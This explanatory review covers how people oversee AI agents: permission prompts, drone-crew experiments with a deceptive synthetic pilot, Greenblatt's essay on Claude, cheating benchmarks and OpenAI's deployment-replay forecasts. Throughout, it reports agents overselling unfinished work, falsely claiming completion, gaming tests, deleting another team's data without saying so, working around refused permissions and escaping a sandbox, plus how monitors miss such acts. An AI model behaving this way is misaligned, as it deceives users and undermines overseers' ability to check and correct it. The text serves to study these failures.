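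Reviewing an agent's plan is also becoming less adequate as oversight. Tang and colleagues found that visible misalignment in real sessions became less common over time, but violations of developers' explicit constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of what remained. Plan review can miss both, because an agent can agree to a constraint in its plan and break it later, and a false report comes only after the work.

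Reviewing the finished code has a different limitation, because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in it. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other respondents. That difference is small enough to be chance. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions. A developer could therefore review all of an agent's code for a year and still know little about how the agent behaved while writing it.

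Permission prompts can reveal something about an agent's conduct if the user reads them. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for a permitted alternative, so Codex may have done nothing wrong. But the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits. If an automated check had handled the requests, the practitioner would have had no reason to wonder.

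Auto mode can also reduce what a user learns. In the February study, Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking, so the user is interrupted less but has fewer chances to see what the agent is unsure about.

In return, the automated check identifies some of the most informative moments. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed other training jobs. The check flagged the commands before they ran. If the product shows someone that attempt, they learn more about the agent than they would by approving a thousand harmless commands.

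None of these approval figures measures how well a person can judge an agent over months. Each tester had one chance to catch one command, while a long-term partner gets many chances and may notice the damage later. If an agent issued one dangerous command a week, and its user had a 5% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one in 26 weeks would be

1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74%

This is much better than 5%, but most of the 26 commands would have run by then. The calculation also assumes that the user has an independent chance of catching a command each week. A user who has stopped reading prompts could miss all 26, and if the agent misbehaved only once, there would be no later chance to catch it.

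It would make sense to keep asking people to judge plans, which they do fairly critically, and to use automated checks to flag the few actions that the checks blocked or that departed from the plan. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that tools highlight important or unexpected actions instead of showing users more of everything. Of their respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Such a record would help most with actions that leave no trace in the code, as long as it was short enough to read.

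## Teams with a synthetic pilot: what joint missions revealed

Members of a flight crew depend on one another constantly, whereas a developer can review a coding agent's plan or finished code without relying on the agent from minute to minute. For most of the 2010s, Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Christopher Myers and colleagues studied crews in which a software agent, or a person posing as one, piloted a simulated drone. In one experiment, probably the closest laboratory analogue to having a misaligned teammate, the pilot worked against its own team and lied about it.

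### Where a team's knowledge lies

Team cognition is the thinking a team does as a unit, such as noticing a change, working out what it means and deciding how to respond. One explanation relies on shared mental models, where a mental model is a person's picture of the task, the equipment and who does what. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how teammates develop compatible models through training, briefings and repeated work, until they can anticipate one another's needs with little discussion. If this knowledge is in people's heads, researchers can study it by questioning members one at a time, for example by asking each person how closely altitude is related to shutter speed and comparing the answers.

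In Cooke's theory of interactive team cognition, a team's thinking takes place in how its members communicate and coordinate. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, argue that a team is likely to fail if its members don't properly share what they know, even if they know everything they need. On this view, researchers have to measure the team while it works.

One of their experiments fits the theory. Twenty teams got better at their missions over a day, but their members' answers about how the task's concepts were related did not become more alike or more accurate. This is modest evidence, because the study was small and a mistake in the questionnaire forced the researchers to drop some items.

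The disagreement affects how one would test an agent. An agent might correctly answer every question about what a navigator needs to know and still not send the information when the navigator needs it. Only joint work, or a good imitation of it, would test whether the agent uses what it knows.

### The same pilot, alone and in a team

The drone crews had to photograph targets. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about the next target. The pilot flew the aircraft and agreed on a suitable height and speed with the photographer, who took the picture and told the others whether it was good. They communicated by text chat, and each mission lasted up to 40 minutes.

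The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the pilot averaged 889 points out of 1,000, better than the novice human pilots in the later experiment. With two human partners, it averaged 608.

Technical faults explain some of the drop. In four missions the agent stopped interacting with its teammates, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. But the agent flew 50 missions, so even if those four had counted as zeros, the other 46 would have averaged only about 661. The agent performed much worse with people than an isolated test with simple partners had suggested.

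The experiment compared 30 teams, ten with each kind of pilot. The novice was an ordinary participant. The expert was an experimenter who followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right moments. Each team flew five missions in a single seven-hour session. Cooke and colleagues report these averages:

| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
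| Team's mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The difference in mission scores between teams with a software pilot and teams with a novice pilot could easily be chance. By other measures, the software pilot flew worse and its teams took longer over each target. Judged on mission scores alone, it would have seemed as good as a beginner. A team's results can hide a weak member, particularly if the others make up for it.

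The researchers distinguish "pushing" information (offering it before anyone asks) from "pulling" it (asking for it). The software pilot could state its own needs but was poor at anticipating its teammates' needs, and its teams pushed less information. In the all-human teams, questions about others' status became less frequent over the missions, presumably because people had learned what to volunteer. They fell from 14.2 to 7.4 in teams with novice pilots but stayed at about 5.5 in teams with the software pilot. Since the teams with the software pilot asked fewer questions from the start, the clearest sign of trouble is that their communication didn't develop.

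Lematta (2019) reports in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* that human teammates appeared to respond to the software pilot's lack of anticipation by anticipating less themselves. Lematta compares this with an experiment on hospital scheduling in which people shared less with an uncooperative agent. If an agent's bad habits spread to its partners, those partners may gradually stop seeing them as bad.

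Cooke and colleagues also tested how teams dealt with setbacks, such as a new target appearing mid-mission. Teams with an expert pilot had about seven times the odds of coping that teams with the software pilot had, and about four times the odds of teams with a novice. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that teams with the software pilot were rigid and adjusted less to changing conditions in their messages, controls and flying.

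### Reading the pattern of messages

If a team's thinking is in its communication, the timing of messages should be informative even without their content. For each target, Cooke and colleagues calculate

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

where I is the time when the navigator gives the target information, N the time when the pilot and photographer negotiate height and speed, and F the time when the photographer confirms a good picture. Suppose these happen one, three and five minutes into a mission. Then κ is 4/2, or 2. If the negotiation comes before the information, κ falls below 1, which shows that the team did things out of order.

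A newer method measures how varied a team's activity is. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, record the state of the messages, controls and aircraft every second, then calculate the entropy of each two-minute window:

H = −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ

Here pₙ is the share of the window spent in state n. A team that stays in one state scores 0, and a team that divides its time equally among four scores 2. When something goes wrong, the researchers time how long the team's activity takes to become unusually varied, reach its most varied point and settle down again. In two experiments, teams reorganised more during failures than in routine flying, and the timing of the change was related to how efficiently they handled targets.

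An automated monitor could calculate such measures during real work without understanding the conversation. But the patterns also depend on factors unrelated to the agent's quality. For example, teams using text chat had lower κ values than teams using voice, and Cooke and colleagues caution that this means they coordinated differently, not necessarily worse.

People's beliefs about their partner may matter too. In the 20-team experiment above, the pilot was always human, but the researchers told half the teams that it was software. Those teams liked the pilot more. They also gave 696 suggestions to teammates, compared with 511 in the other teams, although the difference in averages was not statistically significant. An unusual pattern is therefore a reason to look more closely at an agent, but it doesn't establish what is wrong.

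### When the pilot failed, and when it lied

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 22 teams, each made up of two students and a pilot. An experimenter played the pilot by imitating the earlier agent, which let the researchers decide exactly when it would fail. The students believed the pilot was a software agent. The teams flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart.

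Every mission after the first included a display failure and a pilot failure. A display failure hid information such as height and speed, so the person affected had to ask a teammate for it. In a pilot failure, the pilot misunderstood an instruction, asked for the same information repeatedly, or left before the photographer had a picture. Its teammates then had to repeat the instruction or send the pilot back.

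About 65% of teams overcame the display failures and 64% overcame the pilot failures. Each failure lasted five to seven minutes, according to Grimm and colleagues, so successful teams recovered within that time. Over the ten missions, teams became better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming pilot failures. The decline doesn't show that familiarity made people careless, because the mix of failures varied and the last mission was busier. But it also provides no evidence that more time with an agent makes people better at correcting it.

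The attack came near the end of the last mission. The pilot, supposedly controlled by hackers, flew towards enemy territory while denying it. To stop it, the navigator or photographer had to notice and alert an intelligence officer, played by an experimenter. Only nine of the 22 teams (41%) succeeded. With so few teams, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 61%.

Most teams failed to stop the attack in the time they had, which McNeese and colleagues give as ten minutes and Lematta as 20. Several things should have made the attack easy to catch. During training, the experimenters had pointed out the forbidden location to the navigator and explained what to do if the aircraft headed there. Each team member had a screen showing the aircraft's status, so they didn't have to rely on the pilot's reports. They had also seen the pilot fail repeatedly.

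The pilot's earlier mistakes may have helped conceal the attack. Teammates who had often seen it misunderstand instructions had an innocent explanation for a wrong turn. Similarly, if a coding agent often makes honest errors, its user could mistake a deliberate act for another error. The busier final mission may also have distracted people. Because no team faced the attack in its first mission, the experiment can't show whether six hours of earlier flying together helped or hindered them.

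Trust in the pilot fell, but this doesn't seem to have made people vigilant enough. McNeese and colleagues surveyed the students after the fourth and tenth missions, and average trust fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. The overall difference between the sessions was borderline (p = 0.051). The paper treats the change as a loss of trust, though it describes the direction of the scale in two opposite ways. The second survey came soon after the attack, which may have caused much of the fall. The paper doesn't compare trust between teams that caught the attack and teams that missed it.

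Students wanted a way to monitor the pilot more than they wanted one for their human teammate, with average ratings of 4.18 for the pilot and 3.30 for the teammate. Wanting to monitor the pilot evidently did not ensure that they watched it at the right moment. In the second session, the highest-performing teams enjoyed working with the pilot less and saw it more as a machine. This may have been a sensible adjustment, since the pilot's abilities had not changed and its teammates now knew its faults.

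Lematta counted the same teams' messages that had new content or a new combination of sender and recipient, excluding routine exchanges about targets. Teams averaged about 43 of these in the first mission, 26 in the eighth and 45 in the last, when the attack occurred. Communication had become routine, then varied again when something new happened. High-performing teams sent more of these messages than middling ones, but not significantly more than the weakest, so variety alone is a poor guide to whether a team has understood the problem. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) compares one strong team with one weak one and finds that the strong team communicated more effectively in all three kinds of trouble, though two teams can only illustrate the idea.

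### Which signals bear on alignment

Joint missions exposed several kinds of behaviour that a test of the pilot alone could not. They bear on alignment to very different degrees.

Anticipating a teammate's needs is mostly a skill. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on teams that work at a distance, links the poorer awareness of mixed teams to their agents' lack of anticipation. The software pilot kept information from the photographer because it didn't know what the photographer needed, not because it had a hidden reason. Silence is more worrying if an agent has shown that it understands what a teammate needs and withholds information only when sharing it would lead someone to stop or correct the agent.

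Volunteering bad news is more closely related to alignment, because the agent often loses something by doing so, such as permission to continue. Silence can still have an innocent cause. The software pilot didn't confirm that it had understood messages, whether the news was good or bad. A gap between how often an agent reports its successes and its failures would be more informative. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent reports 95% of its successes without being asked but only 40% of its failures. Poor communication would probably affect both, so the gap suggests that the agent has learned to look successful, though not necessarily that it has a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

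Adapting well to setbacks can be a misleading sign of trustworthiness. In the drone studies, a team scored higher if it found a new way forward. The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 was also very good at this, but it found ways around its sandbox too, and a measure of resilience would have counted that persistence in its favour. For alignment, it matters whether the agent stays within its limits when the permitted routes are closed, and whether it tells its partner that they are closed.

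The attack gave the clearest evidence because the pilot's words contradicted the aircraft's movements. Neither skill nor communication style explains why a pilot would fly to a forbidden place and deny it, although a confused pilot might do the same once. A partner can recognise this contradiction only by checking information the agent doesn't control, such as the aircraft's display or, for a coding agent, a log of its commands.

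Some of these signals appear only when the agent works with a partner, but the partner may not have to be human. The simple software partners in the early tests did not reveal how badly the pilot would coordinate with people. Simulated partners that forget things, change their minds and need information at awkward times might reveal much of this. Simulating how people adapt to an agent over months would be harder. The drone studies don't show that either, because even in the longest one, each team flew for less than seven hours.

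### From a scripted pilot to language models

The software pilot understood only limited English, so the researchers gave its teammates templates for their messages. Some of the poor coordination may have come from this restriction. Agents based on language models don't need such templates and can describe a teammate's needs in detail, but that doesn't mean they will act on those needs.

In a small test reported in *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ten scientific research tasks and a tool for asking a person questions. When the instructions encouraged it to seek feedback, it asked one question across all ten tasks. When the instructions told it to ask before every action, it asked 92. Left to decide for itself, it tended to make assumptions instead of asking, even when important resources were unavailable. Like the synthetic pilot,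 it did little to keep its partner involved, but limited English can't have been the reason.

The test shows how rarely the agent asked questions, but not how well it would have worked with a person, because every question got an automatic reply telling it to continue. Those replies may also explain why its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24 when it had to ask constantly. Other agents may ask more often.

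The same paper reviews existing AI systems for scientific research and finds that in most of them, people set goals and check results. Few support the continuous exchange that the drone missions required.

Lou and colleagues question the assumption in older theories that teammates correct their understanding of one another as they work together, making it more accurate. That assumption is reasonable if a teammate stays much the same, as the software pilot did. But a language-model agent can change with a model update, new tools or new memories, which can leave its partner's understanding of it out of date.

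They also point out that such an agent infers its human partner's preferences and predicts their reactions. This could supply the anticipation that the software pilot lacked, but it could also help the agent work out which bad news its partner is unlikely to discover. Their paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often either happens. Researchers could test this by repeating the attack experiment with language-model pilots, staging the attack on the first day for some teams and after months of joint work for others.

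## A researcher's verdict on Claude after long use, and how reliable such verdicts are

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used Anthropic's Claude models on his own projects for much longer than the few hours the drone crews spent with their pilot. In April 2026 he published an unfavourable verdict on the models in a Redwood Research essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The essay draws mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the older model, in November 2025, so he had used these two models for about five months at most.

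### What Greenblatt found

Greenblatt's main complaint is that the models make their work look better than it is. They oversell results, play down problems or leave them out, and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks that run for a long time without supervision, they also often engage in what researchers call reward hacking: they meet the stated goal in a way the user obviously wouldn't accept, and they don't make this clear in their reports.

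In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to an asynchronous design, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers and said the job was done, although the script had printed errors showing it had failed. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines.

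On conceptual and writing tasks, where no program can check the result, the models barely seemed to try. Greenblatt thinks this has partly different causes from the overselling.

Greenblatt hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct, clear and obviously intentional way, and a model that has left work undone typically admits it as soon as he asks. But he calls one agent's behavior a lie. To stop it quitting early, he required it to output a set sentence declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist, and it sometimes output the sentence when it was false. This may be closer to ticking "I have read the terms and conditions" than to deceiving a person, but it would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

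The problems were worst on large or difficult tasks outside ordinary software engineering. Greenblatt often ran agents under an automated planner, with little human involvement. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming to see these problems much less. His evidence comes from long use, but only partly from close collaboration. In several of his examples, he discovered the problem when he returned to use or inspect the agent's work.

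### Why he calls this misalignment

An agent that leaves a job half done may be unable to finish it. Greenblatt concedes that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from a lack of skill. His case for misalignment is that the models often seemed able to recognise a problem but didn't mention it. He once had AIs build a set of questions that should have taken several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw at once.

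The pattern of unfinished work supports the same conclusion. The models tended to skip the trickier parts, especially when the omission was hard to notice. When an AI reviewer objected, they sometimes claimed time constraints that didn't exist, but they responded much more readily to even a hint from a human user.

This evidence is suggestive, but a quick admission doesn't prove that the model knew about the flaw earlier, because asking about issues also directs its attention to them. Some of the early stopping also has a fairly innocent explanation. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of room in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

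Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent completes a task properly with probability s, an honest report of failure earns no reward, and a failure presented as a success fools the grader with probability q. An honest agent earns s on average. An agent that works equally well but oversells its failures earns s + (1 − s)q, so overselling adds

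(1 − s) × q

As an invented example, if the agent succeeds 95% of the time and fools the grader in 2% of its failures, overselling adds only 0.001 to its average reward. If it succeeds 30% of the time and fools the grader in 60% of its failures, overselling adds 0.42, which more than doubles its reward. Training would then encourage overselling mostly on tasks that are hard to do and hard to check, which is where Greenblatt found it.

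He thinks the models act on a jumble of habits that did well in training, aided by motivated reasoning. He doesn't think they have coherent hidden goals or sabotage work deliberately. Most of what he saw therefore counts as misreporting, and a smaller share as overeager action.

### A coding test near its ceiling

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the same family of models much more favourably. Opus 4.6 and its peers scored close to the maximum on one of the card's measures of honesty in coding.

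A score near the maximum can be accurate for the tasks in the test and still reveal little about harder ones. To catch what Greenblatt describes, a test would need large, vaguely specified jobs near the limit of the model's ability, hours of unattended work, agents that rely on one another's write-ups, and tasks whose results are hard to check. Test builders have good reason to avoid such tasks, because they need to know the right answer to score the test. They can therefore end up measuring honesty mainly on the tasks where a model has least to gain from dishonesty.

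Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's testing covers unusual, very hard tasks and long autonomous runs less well. He adds that developers work to improve the measures they have, and that a fixed set of tasks becomes easier for each new model while users move on to harder ones. He also notes that Mythos Preview cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models, when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat. The honesty score alone does not show this.

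He thinks the system cards differ from his own experience partly because he uses the models in an unusual way and partly because Anthropic relies on its own metrics and its staff's experience. He thinks commercial incentives or other biases might explain some of the remaining difference, but he is unsure how misleading the company's account was.

### How AI company staff see the same facts

The most substantial comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* came from Sam, who works at an AI company and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned". Sam accepted most of Greenblatt's observations and now thinks models are more misaligned in this sense than Sam had believed. But Sam also wanted to give weight to the problems that haven't appeared. A few years ago, it seemed plausible that models this capable would scheme against their overseers, persistently seek power, or deliberately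 manipulate their own training, and Sam sees none of this in current models. The behaviors Greenblatt observed are less adversarial than scheming, and Sam expects them to be easier to detect and measure.

Greenblatt agreed that current models are very unlikely to be scheming, but he didn't find this very reassuring because he had never expected scheming at this level of ability. Looking back, he thinks he would have put the chance at about 2% for a model like Mythos Preview. He was surprised that companies hadn't trained away obvious cheating, which he had expected them to do fairly easily.

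Another commenter agreed with Sam and added that progress on visible misalignment is real but slower than the growth in what people use AI for. This commenter would concentrate on measuring and monitoring scheming, since there is not much to fix at the moment. Greenblatt wants work on countermeasures to start now because there may never be a warning. If AIs were scheming by the time they could do all AI research, he guesses there would be only a 50% chance of "smoking gun" evidence.

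Sam and Greenblatt hardly disagree about how Opus 4.6 behaves. Sam compares it with the dangerous systems that researchers once feared. Greenblatt compares it with a human colleague, whom he would consider pathologically dishonest for behaving this way, and with the demands of safety research, which he thinks people will soon want to hand over to AI. Neither thinks current models are aligned enough for that work. Greenblatt's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an agent's report, because a report can be badly misleading even if the agent isn't plotting anything.

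One commenter thought Greenblatt was too generous in blaming "subconscious" habits, since a model trying its best to do whatever training rewarded could behave the same way. Another, Wei Dai, worried more about a lack of skill. Users can notice when an agent cuts corners, but if developers fixed the corner-cutting, a model that tried hard and still got the answer wrong might produce work that looked good to everyone, including the model itself.

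Sam and Greenblatt both believe that models usually admit mistakes when asked directly, but this may not hold for other models or tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking an agent is an easy check, but its denial is only weak evidence that it did nothing wrong.

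### How much weight one expert's impressions can bear

Greenblatt knew which model he was using, chose the tasks and decided what counted as overselling. He also drew on what other people had told him, especially people outside AI companies. Readers can't rerun his projects. He estimates that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he doesn't say how many runs he counted.

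His comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 shows why the choice of tasks matters. He saw much more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6, but around the time it came out, he had also started giving agents more of the very hard, loosely graded tasks that seem to encourage cheating. He says this might explain much of the difference. A controlled test would have given both models the same tasks.

An experiment by METR shows how far experienced people can misjudge their own work with AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR asked 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

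The slowdown finding is now out of date because it comes from early-2025 tools. METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), estimated that ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new developers took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR also thought the experiment probably understated the benefit, because some developers wouldn't take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. Such dependence on a tool makes it harder to measure how people would work without it.

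The 2025 result undermines Greenblatt's verdict less than it might seem to. The developers erred in AI's favour, and he describes making the same mistake, thinking a project is going well until he discovers how little the agent has achieved. The trial does cast doubt on anyone's sense of an overall rate or average, so Greenblatt could easily be wrong about how often Claude oversells its work. He is unlikely to be wrong about a specific event, such as whether his new computers had been set up.

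Other users describe similar behavior. One commenter on the essay wrote that Opus 4.6 would break code several times a week and then claim that the newly failing test had already been failing. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, found that Claude had adjusted a graph to make it look right by dropping one source of uncertainty and then smoothing the curve. These accounts make it less likely that the problem lies only in how Greenblatt sets up his agents. But people are more likely to write about work that went wrong, so these accounts aren't evidence of how common the problem is.

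Even thousands of reports have this weakness. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted the complaints by type, putting 43.4% under overeagerness and only 6.0% under reward hacking, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to complain about a deleted folder than about a misleading report they believed, so the collection probably undercounts the conduct that worries Greenblatt most.

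A verdict based on months of use also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of the essay, and one commenter who tried it found it less prone to doing only part of a task.

### Turning impressions into tests

Greenblatt's complaints are specific enough for researchers to test. They can set the tasks and define cheating in advance, then run many models under the same conditions. On tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. Agents also did easier versions of some tasks and overstated what they had achieved. These findings support Greenblatt's impression and come from tasks he didn't choose.

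The cheating is hard to detect. Greenblatt often had a second AI review the first one's work, but a flattering write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a reviewer's judgement by planting opportunities to cheat and using a program to detect when an AI takes them. However, the program can catch only the kinds of cheating that the test's builders planted opportunities for.

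Greenblatt also suspected that models behave worse after seeing poor conduct earlier in a project. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested a similar idea in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Testing each agent alone could therefore seriously understate cheating in long projects with many agents.

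Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, broadly compares current models by measuring how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

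| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With differences this large, a verdict on two Claude models can't stand for "current AIs" in general. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model would score 4% if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would have an experience much more like Greenblatt's.

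Low cheating rates don't guarantee candid reports either. The model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test is one of two described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), which reports that both took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

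This fits what Greenblatt expected. He predicted that the problems that are easiest to notice and measure would improve fairly quickly, but was much less sure that overselling would. He gave a 70% chance that the conduct he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and 45% that it would be almost completely gone. These forecasts run until April 2027 and apply to tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6, so Gray Swan's results on ordinary tasks can't settle them.

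A fairer check would give several models the same difficult projects and have experts who don't know which model wrote each report compare it with what the agent actually did. The experts would need plenty of time, and some work could only be judged later. One commenter on the essay points out that a strategy memo nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months, once its predictions have succeeded or failed. People who work with an agent for a long time are well placed to make such delayed checks, provided they keep its original reports. Judging a research agenda in AI safety would take much longer, and experts might still disagree after several years.

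## Replaying real conversations as a test

Greenblatt's verdict drew on real work, but nobody can rerun his projects with a different model. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, is meant to provide repeatable evidence from real use before a model is released. Researchers take conversations that people had with an existing model and have an unreleased model write the next reply. No user receives the new replies, so a bad one does no harm. Anthropic ran a similar test on a smaller scale when it replayed a week of staff prompts before the internal release of Mythos Preview, but that test missed the incidents that followed. OpenAI's version is much larger and produces numerical forecasts that the company can check later.

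### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the existing model, each with the conversation that led up to it. Remove identifying details and delete everything after the user's message, including the old model's reply.
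2. Have the new model reply to the same message.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each kind of misconduct and have another model apply it to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

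Few safety tests include anything like the last step. A model's score on a set of tricky prompts isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter a problem, so later use can't show that the score was wrong.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved misreporting, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

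One of the nine was lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or making up a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.2's old conversations, the rate was 198.2, so the researchers forecast that the behaviour would roughly triple. After release, the real rate was 206.8. They measure the error as

E = max(f/r, r/f)

where f is the forecast and r the real rate. Here E is 206.8/198.2, or about 1.04. Anyone who had assumed that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2.

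Most forecasts were less accurate than that one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or a little under 7.

### Did the forecasts beat simpler methods?

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replaying real conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated these figures, which are less conclusive than they sound.

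These figures represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the replay and 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts, spread over three releases. All 13 concern forbidden content, because the challenging prompts don't cover misreporting. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had ever failed them, so they could only predict no change, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the replay scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. The replay still did better, but the sample is too small to say by how much. Across all 20 behaviours, the replay's predictions were correct for 84% of the large changes.

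A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the replay would be more accurate than this baseline for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but had no advantage on average. Those 11 included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed markedly, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed about the same.

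OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes are the most important to predict before a release, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change. If the replay predicts that the rate of an unwanted behaviour will double, the developer has to decide whether the new model is worse or the simulation is inaccurate.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin. Williams and colleagues report all this, along with two errors they found afterwards, and correcting each error made the replay look worse.

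### Calculator hacking

Replaying conversations can reveal behavior that the old model never showed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT across these releases. An automated search of the replayed conversations found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing the model.

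This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the habit when they ran that search. It was also the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the forecasts, so a similar search might still miss a rarer problem.

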